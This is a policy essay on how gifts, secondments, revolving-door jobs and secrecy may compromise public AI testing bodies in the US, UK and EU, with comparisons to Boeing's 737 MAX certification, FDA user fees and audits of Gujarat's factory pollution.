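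In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used public CVs to follow American bank regulators' careers. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was intense, although even more people joined the regulatory agencies at those times. If banks rewarded leniency with jobs, more regulators should have left when enforcement was light. Lucca and colleagues thought banks were paying for knowledge of complicated rules. That gives regulators a different bad incentive, to favour complicated rules. The study measured staff movements across whole states, so it could have missed individual regulators who did favours for a future employer.

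The results most likely differ because employers were hiring for different things. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner approves its applications, and it can see which examiners are generous. A law firm that defends companies in court wants someone who has won difficult cases. A bank facing strict enforcement wants someone who understands the rules.

The hope of a job at an AI company may make a public body's testing tougher but its reports gentler. A company hiring someone to attack its models wants a person who finds serious flaws, so an AISI red-teamer who hopes to work at Anthropic has a strong reason to break Anthropic's safeguards. A manager who negotiates access or decides how to word a public report might impress the same company by being easy to deal with. A public body that wanted to limit the risk of gentler reports would restrict its managers and negotiators before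 its red team.

AISI has made far too few decisions to test statistically whether evaluators who later join a developer approve more often than those who do not. A researcher would need about 440 independent decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between approval rates of 60% and 69%. AISI had tested just over 30 models by October 2025.

All three studies concern officials who later joined an industry. They did not measure what former employees do when they enter government, how secondees behave while a company still employs them, or whether unpaid advisers favour the companies that pay their salaries. The patent result is a reason for concern at an agency whose officials negotiate with possible employers, but it is poor evidence against a researcher who has already left OpenAI and sold her shares.

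## Whether disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules work

Most conflict-of-interest rules predate AI testing, and lawmakers wrote them to address bribes, shareholdings and job offers. They deal well with an evaluator who owns shares in OpenAI, but less well with an institute that needs access to OpenAI's next model.

Suppose a developer offers a public testing body early access to its next model, $1 million in credits for its cloud service, a company-paid engineer for six months, and an executive's unpaid advice one day a month. The law treats this offer differently depending on whether the body is American, British or part of the European Commission.

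### American rules

Early access raises the fewest legal problems. The American center can sign an agreement with the developer, as it has with five companies, and no official receives anything personally. It can also use a cooperative research agreement, under which the law protects the company's trade secrets and lets the laboratory keep jointly produced data confidential for up to five years. The public usually learns the partner's name and the subject, but not the terms.

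Developers can also give the government a model before their other partners get it, through the voluntary vetting under the June 2026 executive order, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

The credits would be a gift to the agency, and a federal agency may not use gifts to add to the money Congress gives it unless a statute allows this. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, has such a statute for gifts of property that help its work. Lawyers could argue about whether credits for someone else's computers are property or a service, but a cooperative research agreement avoids the argument because it covers both. Neither the statute nor an agreement requires NIST to announce what the credits are worth.

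Lending the engineer to the government could break criminal law. One federal statute bars a government employee from working on a matter that affects her own finances or those of her outside employer or a company where she has arranged a future job. Testing her employer's model would be such a matter. Another statute bars outsiders from paying a government employee for her government work. Breaking either statute carries a maximum sentence of one year in prison, or five years if the offence is wilful.

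The salary law exempts special government employees, whom an agency appoints for no more than 130 days in any 365. Six months of five-day weeks comes to 130 days, so the engineer would just qualify, and her company could keep paying her. The conflict law would still apply, so she would need a written waiver to test her employer's models. Universities and many nonprofits can lend the government staff for longer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but for-profit companies cannot.

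She could also stay a company employee and work at NIST as the partner's researcher under a cooperative agreement. She would not be a government employee, so neither criminal law would normally cover her, but she also could not make decisions for the government. Oddly, fewer ethics laws apply to her the closer she stays to the company.

An agency that wants to use an unpaid adviser must comply with the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies or where another law allows it. Congress wanted to prevent volunteers from claiming payment later. The agency can comply by having the adviser waive payment in writing beforehand or by appointing the adviser as an unpaid special government employee.

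The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory committees to have a balanced membership, give public notice of meetings and provide access to records. A court applied this law to the National Security Commission on AI. Subcommittees that report to the main committee can usually meet in private. A member who serves as an individual expert becomes a special government employee and normally files a confidential financial statement. A member who represents an industry is not a government employee, so the criminal conflict-of-interest law does not apply. A cloud executive who sits as an industry representative may therefore disclose less about their finances than a professor who serves as an individual expert on the same committee.

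### British rules

AISI does not need a special law to accept early access, and officials can agree the terms with the developer. The public learns about the arrangement from announcements and test reports.

For the credits, under Treasury guidance, departments should keep a register of gifts received, with the estimated value of each and what happened to it, but they are not generally required to publish the register. The department's most senior official answers to Parliament for its resources and is responsible for the decision to accept a gift.

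Britain's rules on borrowing engineers from companies are much looser than those of the United States. A department can take an engineer on secondment without an open competition, normally for up to two years, and the company can remain her employer and keep paying her. The secondment agreement should commit her to civil service standards of conduct, and her manager should keep her away from work that affects her employer. No general rule appears to require the department to publish her name.

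Ministers can appoint an unpaid adviser directly. If the adviser joins a public board, a code of conduct requires them to declare private interests that conflict, or could appear to conflict, with their duties. If the adviser has no board seat, the appointment letter may contain the only conditions on the role.

Anyone can ask for records of these arrangements under the Freedom of Information Act. AISI is part of a government department, which normally has 20 working days to answer. The department can withhold information to protect national security or commercial interests, or because the information was given in confidence. If it cites national security or commercial interests, it must usually weigh the public interest in releasing the information.

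The rules on officials' later jobs have changed since Sunak joined Anthropic. The government closed ACOBA in October 2025, the month after the committee wrote to Sunak. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers' applications, the Civil Service Commission handles those of the most senior officials, and departments decide most of the rest. The restrictions can still last two years. They are not criminal law, but the government can ask a former minister who seriously breaks them to repay severance money.

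Sunak's conditions show how detailed the restrictions can be. ACOBA barred him from lobbying and limited his advice to strategy, economics and geopolitics, and Anthropic confirmed in writing that other staff would deal with the British government. Those limits have expired, but a separate parliamentary rule bans him from paid lobbying while he is an MP.

### European rules

The EU's AI Office can accept voluntary early access, and can demand access under the AI Act if it has grounds for an evaluation. People can request its documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation.

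EU institutions can accept donations, but large ones that bring significant running costs need the consent of the European Parliament and the member states. A separate rule allows companies to give help in kind to promote themselves, but only exceptionally and if there is no conflict of interest. The AI Office would struggle to meet the conflict-of-interest condition if it accepted credits from a developer it regulates.

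The European Commission takes "seconded national experts" from public administrations and, in exceptional cases, from nonprofit universities and research bodies, so an AI developer could not lend it an engineer this way. The Commission could hire the engineer on a temporary contract, but she would then need the Commission's permission to accept money from the developer.

The executive could not join the AI Act's scientific panel because of his tie to a developer. The Act also requires each panel member to make a public declaration of interests. He could join the Act's advisory forum, which is meant to include companies alongside civil society and academics.

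| Gift | Place | Allowed? | Who approves | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early model access | US | Yes | NIST, or national-security agencies under the June 2026 order | Usually the partner's name, rarely the terms |
| | UK | Yes | AISI and its department | Announcements and test reports |
| | EU | Yes, and sometimes compulsory | The Commission | Documents on request, with exceptions |
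| Compute credits | US | Yes, under gift law or a research agreement | The Commerce Department or NIST | Sometimes the partner, with no duty to announce the value |
| | UK | Yes | The department's most senior official | The gift register, on request |
| | EU | Doubtful for a body that regulates the donor | The Commission, plus Parliament and member states for some large gifts | Documents on request, with exceptions |
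| Company engineer | US | Up to 130 days a year as a special employee, or under a research agreement | The agency, with a waiver for conflicts | Waivers, on request |
| | UK | Yes, normally for up to two years | The department | No routine list |
| | EU | Only as a temporary employee | The Commission | Little about individuals |
| Unpaid adviser | US | Yes, if he waives pay or receives a special appointment | The agency | Committee meetings and records, but rarely his finances |
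| | UK | Yes | The minister or department | Board members' declared interests |
| | EU | Barred from the scientific panel, eligible for the advisory forum | The Commission | Panel members' declarations and the forum's membership |

American law restricts the engineer most because her company salary resembles a private payment to an official. The center could hire someone else in her place, but it could not replace early access to a model, for which the law requires little more than an agreement.

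### Ian Hogarth's investments

Ian Hogarth was a technology investor when the government made him chair of the team that became AISI. The British rules handled his personal conflict of interest fairly well.

Four of Ian Hogarth's investments fell within the team's work: Anthropic, Stability AI and the smaller AI companies Conjecture and Lakera. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged not to profit personally from Stability AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. He also sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although officials considered it outside the team's work.

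He sold his stakes at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not gain from anything that happened to the companies afterwards, including Anthropic's growth. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies he had invested in, and not to share what he learned as chair with his outside businesses.

Hogarth kept his job at Plural, an investment firm, and promised to withdraw from its decisions about companies directly within AISI's scope. The published entry records this but omits the size of each stake, the dates of sale and any occasion when he stepped aside, so readers cannot check whether he had to act on his promise.

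A declared conflict does not prove misconduct. Hogarth's declaration is evidence that he and the department identified the conflict and acted on it. But selling his shares did not change AISI's need for Anthropic's models.

### Matt Clifford and ARIA

Matt Clifford chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which uses public money to fund high-risk science. His case is a test of the conflict-of-interest rules, not of whether a company can change a safety finding, because ARIA does not evaluate AI models.

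Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to the science minister (McDonald 2026). In August they agreed that he could remain ARIA's chair if he withdrew from decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use the agency's information to help the company. The department's interim permanent secretary approved the terms. The public learned of the job on 2 September, nearly five weeks after officials did.

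*Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that Clifford was to manage Anthropic's relations with governments outside North America. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a global lobbying role and said that keeping both posts created a "clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked what assessment the government had made and whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

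Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from MPs had forced him out. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reported that Onwurah still had questions after he resigned.

McDonald let Clifford stay until 6 November, under stricter terms than those of August, so that ARIA could manage the change. Clifford had to withdraw from any decision about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. He could not use his position to raise Anthropic's profile or help it raise money, and he had to report any public stance by Anthropic that might clash with his duties. ARIA had to tell the department every two weeks whether it had used these safeguards, and it could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during the period.

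The partnership ban restricted ARIA as well as Clifford. This suggests that recusal did not seem sufficient, since the rest of the board could have considered a partnership without him. The wording on the wider AI sector was hard to apply because ARIA funds a lot of AI-related research and someone had to decide which benefits were disproportionate.

Nobody has shown that Clifford misused his position. The government assessed the conflict before he started, so the formal process worked to that extent. But he resigned only after the public and MPs could judge the arrangement. McDonald's reply did not explain the reasoning behind the August assessment or answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious for recusal, though he ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts.

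Outsiders would have had trouble discovering the arrangement. When Parliament created ARIA, it left the agency outside the Freedom of Information Act. People can request records from the department that sponsors ARIA, but they have to know what to ask about.

### Yoshua Bengio's overlapping roles

Yoshua Bengio's case shows what governments disclose when one expert has several public roles. It does not involve a gift from a company, because he does not work for an AI developer.

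Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report for the British government. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Canadian institute he founded, because the report needed researchers who answered to its chair. Kahl (2026) reported in *One Expert, Many Seats* that officials prepared the conflicts assessment that procurement law requires. A minister who was asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary answered that the law required only confirmation that an assessment existed, and did not say whether a summary would follow.

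In July 2025 Bengio joined the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, the AISI research fund with several corporate donors. The fund later awarded LawZero, his nonprofit, up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff and overheads. That is within the fund's usual range.

In October 2026 a member of the Lords asked about the award, the board's part in funding decisions, and its members' declared interests and recusals. The government gave the amount and said the board has no role in choosing individual grants, which removes the most obvious worry. It did not address declared interests or recusals, though Kahl fairly points out that this does not mean there were none.

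An adviser can affect who wins money by helping to set a fund's priorities, even if he never sees an application. The Alignment Project published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so Bengio could have influenced the call only if AISI had consulted him beforehand. The government could settle this by disclosing when AISI first consulted him.

Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel and co-chairs the UN's. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must publish his declaration of interests for the EU panel, so a British reader may learn more from it than from the Lords answers. No government can supervise all of an expert's appointments, but AISI could ask whether Bengio's other roles affect his work for it and publish a short answer.

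### The American framework that nobody can read

The June 2026 executive order told an interagency group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for testing models before release. De Mooy (2026) noted that the order did not require the group to disclose how it assesses models. Officials went through the finished framework with companies in August but planned to give details only to participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

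Critics with very different politics objected to the decision. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute thought the decision could lead to a licensing system agreed in private. In Fortune (2026) two days later, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, argued that a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies know what's in it.

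Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the US Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. Ten days later, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for records, according to a declaration Protect Democracy (2026) filed in court. The group sued on 1 September, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Later that month, it narrowed its request to four kinds of record.

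On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised the government's list:

| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
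|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and internal or privileged advice |
| A draft executive order, 24 May 2026 | 7 | Internal or privileged advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a model early | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

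The government has a good case for keeping the messages secret. The partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and an attacker who knew which firms had an unreleased model could try to steal it from the one with the weakest security. The government could still publish the number of partners and how it chose them.

The case for hiding the whole framework is weaker. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and describing exactly how it tests cyberweapons might do so. But readers would not learn how to attack anything from knowing how long a review lasts, who conducts it or whether a company can appeal. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, told Mitchell in *SCOOP* that security and transparency could go together.

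The government identified the draft order as the record covering its legal authority and withheld it without citing national security. Officials often have good reason to keep lawyers' advice on a draft private. But they could publish a separate statement of the authority they are using, and the public would learn more from that than from an abandoned draft.

The secrecy also affects AISI. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. British officials who had read the framework could have judged whether a written rule or an informal request caused September's delay.

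Nobody outside the process can tell whether developers helped write the terms or how strict the terms are. This does not imply capture, because outsiders would be equally unable to see a strict framework.

Freedom of information requests are a poor substitute for routine publication because they are slow. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for a response, suing in the meantime, and was refused all the records it had requested. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that simple requests to the US Education Department took 171 days on average. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, so records about a test could easily arrive after the developer has replaced the model.

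### The halt to the center's reports

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the American center, then called CAISI, to pause its public reports on model reviews while they carried out the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* took this from a Wall Street Journal story that relied on unnamed sources. By August, members of Congress were asking about the missing reports, according to ABC News.

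Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as far as possible. In *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), released by his office, he accepted that the government had to protect infrastructure and stop adversaries from stealing technology. He also described the classified process that the executive order had created for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

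Budd's best example was the center's earlier work on DeepSeek. The center helped American businesses avoid unsafe software by publishing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Those models are open-weight, so the center was not protecting a developer's unreleased product.

Secrecy is easier to justify before a developer has fixed a flaw, because a report explaining how to turn a chatbot into a hacking tool could do harm. But the center could publish after the fix, or state the severity and leave out the method. OpenAI repaired the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a business day, so the delay need not be long. A pause on all reports also covers models that passed their tests and flaws that companies fixed months ago.

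According to the public evidence, the administration was responsible for the pause, and none of it shows that a developer asked for one. Developers may still have benefited, because the center stopped publishing any developer's bad results.

### What AISI discloses

AISI publishes more about individual tests than its American counterpart does, as its Zero Energy report showed, but less about the agreements behind them. The British government has published a February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic, which ACOBA described as non-binding and which includes cooperation with AISI on evaluating models and security risks. AISI does not appear to have published its testing agreements with developers, so outsiders cannot see how much notice a company must give before withdrawing a model, or whether the company can ask for changes to a report.

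If AISI published its agreements with developers, it would have to leave some details out, because the agreements may describe how AISI protects unreleased models, and a thief could use that information. That reason wouldn't apply to a clause giving a developer ten days to comment on a draft report, which readers need to know about to judge how independent the report was.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute described its part in a government commitment to see advanced AI developed with "appropriate transparency" and said that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. Publishing a standard version of its own agreement would add no requirements beyond those developers had already accepted.

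### Recusal when the whole institute depends on a company

Personal recusal cannot cure institutional dependence, because the colleague who takes over a test needs the same access to the model.

The ban on partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic is close to recusal by a whole institution. ARIA could accept it because it can fund other researchers and work with other companies. If AISI had stopped dealing with Anthropic for the same two months, it would have lost any chance to test Anthropic's new models before release.

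A body can reduce the effect of dependence through a narrower kind of recusal. AISI could separate the staff who negotiate access from those who decide what to publish. A manager who has spent weeks persuading OpenAI to provide its next model would then have no say over a damaging report on the last one. The decision-makers would still know that AISI needed OpenAI, but their own success would not depend on keeping the company happy. Giving the decision to an outside panel could separate it further from the negotiations, provided the panel's members had no ties to developers and could read the full results.

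AISI could also promise to publish a summary of every pre-deployment test within, say, 60 days of a model's release, unless a named official certified that there was still a security reason to withhold it. Developers would know the rule before handing over a model. Evaluators would no longer have to decide each time whether publishing a finding was worth the risk of annoying the company, though they could still soften the wording.

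None of these measures would give AISI access that a developer refused. Publishing refusals might help a little, because a developer that withheld a model would have to explain its decision publicly. The explanation might be good, as Anthropic's probably was in September.

### What a public register should contain

A register of contributions should record what a company gave, on what terms and which work it affected. Filling one in for the Zero Energy test shows how much is already public:

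| Field | Entry for the GPT-6.2 Astra test |
|---|---|
| Giver and recipient | OpenAI and AISI |
| Contribution | An unreleased model with its cyber safeguards off |
| Dates | Tests from 10 to 13 November 2026; date of the request unknown |
| Amount requested and supplied | 12 runs; AISI's original request unknown |
| Value and how the body calculated it | About $2,000 of model use at the median price per run; no market price for early access |
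| Available substitutes | None before release |
| Limits on use | Unknown |
| Developer's rights over the report | Unknown |
| Changes the developer requested, and AISI's response | Unknown |
| Approving official and conflict check | Unknown |
| Work affected | The report of 1 December 2026 |
| Information withheld, reason and review date | Unknown |

AISI could fill most of the gaps from its own files. The most useful missing entry is probably the amount AISI requested, which would show whether OpenAI or AISI limited the test.

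Entries for credits should give the list price, the amount the body used and what it would have paid elsewhere. Entries for people should give the employer, the payer, any right to return to the company, the dates and the subjects each person has withdrawn from. For a junior secondee, the register could give a job title instead of her name and a range of values instead of her exact shareholding.

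The register should also include refusals and withdrawals, because a list of gifts alone would make developers look more helpful than they were. Mythos 5.1 would have an entry even though Anthropic supplied nothing. The entry would list the date of AISI's request, the reason the company gave and the date access returned.

AISI would have to delay publishing some entries, because announcing that it had received an unreleased model could reveal a developer's launch plans. It could publish those entries on the release date or after six months, whichever came first, and in the meantime show them in full to an auditor or a parliamentary committee with security clearance. Each withheld detail would need a review date, so that information about a flaw did not stay secret after the flaw was fixed.

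The work would be modest. At the pace of its first two years, AISI would make one or two model entries a month.

A developer might contribute less if it had to publicly explain the limits it sets on its contributions. The body could reduce that risk by using the same disclosure form for every company and letting each add a short comment. If a developer refused to lend a model unless the conditions stayed secret, the body would learn something useful about those conditions.

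The center's reports stopped on instructions from above, and officials could stop a voluntary register the same way. Congress or Parliament should therefore require the register by law, set publication deadlines and give an auditor access to the underlying agreements.

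## Evidence from regulators in other industries

Outsiders have seen too few of AISI's agreements and drafts to know how developers' help affects its findings, but some older industries have much longer public records. In the United States, aircraft makers' employees check planes for the regulator, and drug companies pay for the review of their own medicines. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and companies in many countries pay for trials of the drugs they sell.

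A company has more leverage over a public body if it can withdraw what it supplies, choose the examiner or see the results first. The public body also has leverage if it can refuse to approve the company's product.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

An American airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks on its behalf. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, a large manufacturer runs its own unit of these employees. Boeing pays the engineers in its unit, who are called authorized representatives, but their job is to act for the FAA when they check a design.

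The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

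In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented four occasions on which Boeing's representatives failed to act on the FAA's behalf. The committee's investigators spent 18 months on the case and collected about 600,000 pages of records.

In the first, a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a representative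 agreed.

In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly, the two problems that later brought down both planes. Boeing did not address the concerns properly, and the representative did not report them to the FAA. Another representative knew in 2017 and 2018 that Boeing was delivering planes with a sensor warning that did not work, and did not tell the FAA either.

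In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39% of the representatives who answered perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Much of this was within the rules. Boeing had no duty to share the simulator result, and the committee accepted that the representatives broke no regulation in some of the cases where they stayed silent. A separate audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes. But it found that limits in the FAA's guidance led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. It also concluded that the scheme did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were "adequately independent" of the company, as Fierce Sensors'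 *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported.

The FAA would very probably have made different decisions if it had had the missing information. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version of MCAS with more power to move the plane's tail surface at low speed. Hours later, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. If they had known about it and the simulator test, they would have had good reason to refuse.

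Delegation does not explain everything that went wrong. FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers, for example over the 787's lightning protection. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff in 2020, 49% of those who answered believed that nobody would address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason for not reporting them. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying until the second crash.

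Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020 as a result of the investigation, according to *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General's Second Report* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2021). The law kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the plane without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people who join a manufacturer's unit and assign them an FAA adviser. Before delegating checks on critical features, it must also review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The law bans managers from interfering with the unit members' work and bars the FAA from paying its own staff bonuses for meeting manufacturers' schedules.

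Some pressure remained after these changes. The law required a review by outside experts, who reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation harder. They found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through pay and furlough decisions.

Boeing had little reason to withdraw its engineers, because that would have delayed the FAA's certification of a plane Boeing was rushing to sell in competition with Airbus. But Boeing chose the examiners and saw their results before the FAA did. The FAA's power to refuse the certificate was of little use while the agency did not know what Boeing knew.

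AISI could easily end up in the same position, because developers choose which internal results to share with it. A legal duty to disclose results as alarming as those of the ten-second test would reduce this risk more than a longer testing period would.

### Drug companies' fees and deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. Until 1992 taxpayers paid for the reviews and the agency had no deadlines. That year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies, and the agency promised faster decisions in return. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the current agreement runs until September 2027.

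Fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The share has since risen. FDA fact sheets from the early 2020s put industry's contribution at about two-thirds of the agency's human drugs programme, although that programme also includes generic drugs and other work. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data.

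The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. The original deadlines were six months for "priority" drugs, which are expected to improve significantly on existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. The standard deadline fell to ten months in 1997. For most novel drugs, the deadline is now counted from the end of a 60-day filing period, so companies wait about eight months for a priority decision and 12 for a standard one.

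A drug company cannot punish the FDA by withholding its fee, because the FDA will not review the drug without the fee. The company also pays whether the agency approves the drug or rejects it. Drug companies instead have leverage as a group, because the FDA negotiates its deadlines with them before each renewal of the fee program and could lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it misses those deadlines (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). The fees therefore reward the agency for speed more than for leniency.

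The FDA's average drug review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Patients got the drugs sooner, and any harm from the deadlines has to be weighed against that benefit.

In 2008, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In their original figures, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

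The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the FDA's own records had also missed many. His corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5% of the 226 others (about 11), so a few errors could change the result noticeably.

In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues tried again with more data. They first examined the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Before the six-month deadline for priority drugs, a drug still under review was less likely to win approval in the sixth month than in the fourth. After the deadline was introduced, it was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. For standard drugs, approvals bunched in the twelfth month under the first deadline and in the tenth month after Congress shortened it. This is very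 good evidence that the deadlines changed the FDA's behaviour.

Among 337 drugs approved under deadlines, approval in the last two months before a deadline multiplied the odds of a new black-box warning by 3.27 and the odds of a safety withdrawal by 6.92. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so multiplying them by 3.27 would raise a 5% risk to about 15%.

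This part of the work is much more contested. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 dataset contained clear errors and the analysis omitted obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added those factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist and had been part of the dispute since 2008, so both sides had earlier positions to defend.

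Another explanation is that drugs with worrying side effects may take longer to review, making them more likely to reach the deadline and to cause harm later, even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for the disease, the drug's novelty and whether it had priority status, and they compared the results with those for drugs from before the deadlines were introduced. But these controls don't measure how worried the reviewers were about a particular drug. The deadlines clearly influenced when the FDA decided, but it is still uncertain whether they led it to approve drugs it should have rejected or labelled differently.

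Deadlines constrain AI testers more than they constrain the FDA. A drug stays off the market until the FDA decides, even if the agency is late, but a developer can release its model if AISI runs out of time to test it. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory American tests would also allow this.

### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The factories chose and paid the firms, and by 2009 the auditors, the factories and the state regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. The regulator asked four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, to help it test a better system, and they published the results in 2013.

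The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories in two cities to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. To check the auditors' readings, they sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants soon afterward, using the same methods. Few studies of conflicts of interest measure so directly whether examiners are lying.

Under the old system, 29% of auditors' reports falsely put pollution below the legal limit, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that runs such trials. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, when 59% were. They placed nearly three-quarters of factories just below the limit, while independent measurements put only 19% there.

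The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

The factories also polluted less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary between factories), and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the fall as 28%. The dirtiest factories made the cuts, since they had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Penalties included temporarily cutting off water or electricity, which had happened to almost 10% of factories in the year before the trial.

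The researchers changed several things at once, so they could not measure how much each one contributed:

| Feature | Old system | New system | How it could improve honesty by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | Random assignment | A harsh auditor no longer risks losing the client |
| Source of payment | The factory | A central pool | The factory cannot withhold payment |
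| Fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees | The auditor can afford to do every test |
| Back-checks | None | Independent staff repeated 20% of readings | The auditor may get caught |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | Paid in the second year | Honesty earns more |

A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so an auditor who was paid 24,000 would have lost money by doing it properly. Some of the false reports may have come from auditors skipping tests to save money rather than to please the factory. A higher fee could have reduced those reports even if factories had continued to choose their own auditors.

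Comparing the two years gives only weak evidence of the bonus's effect, because the bonus started in the second year, when auditors had also had longer to get used to the back-checks. A trial with four groups of about 118 factories could have separated the effects of random assignment and back-checks by giving one group random assignment, another back-checks, a third both and the last neither. But the regulator wanted a system that worked, and combining the changes gave it the best chance of getting one. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state.

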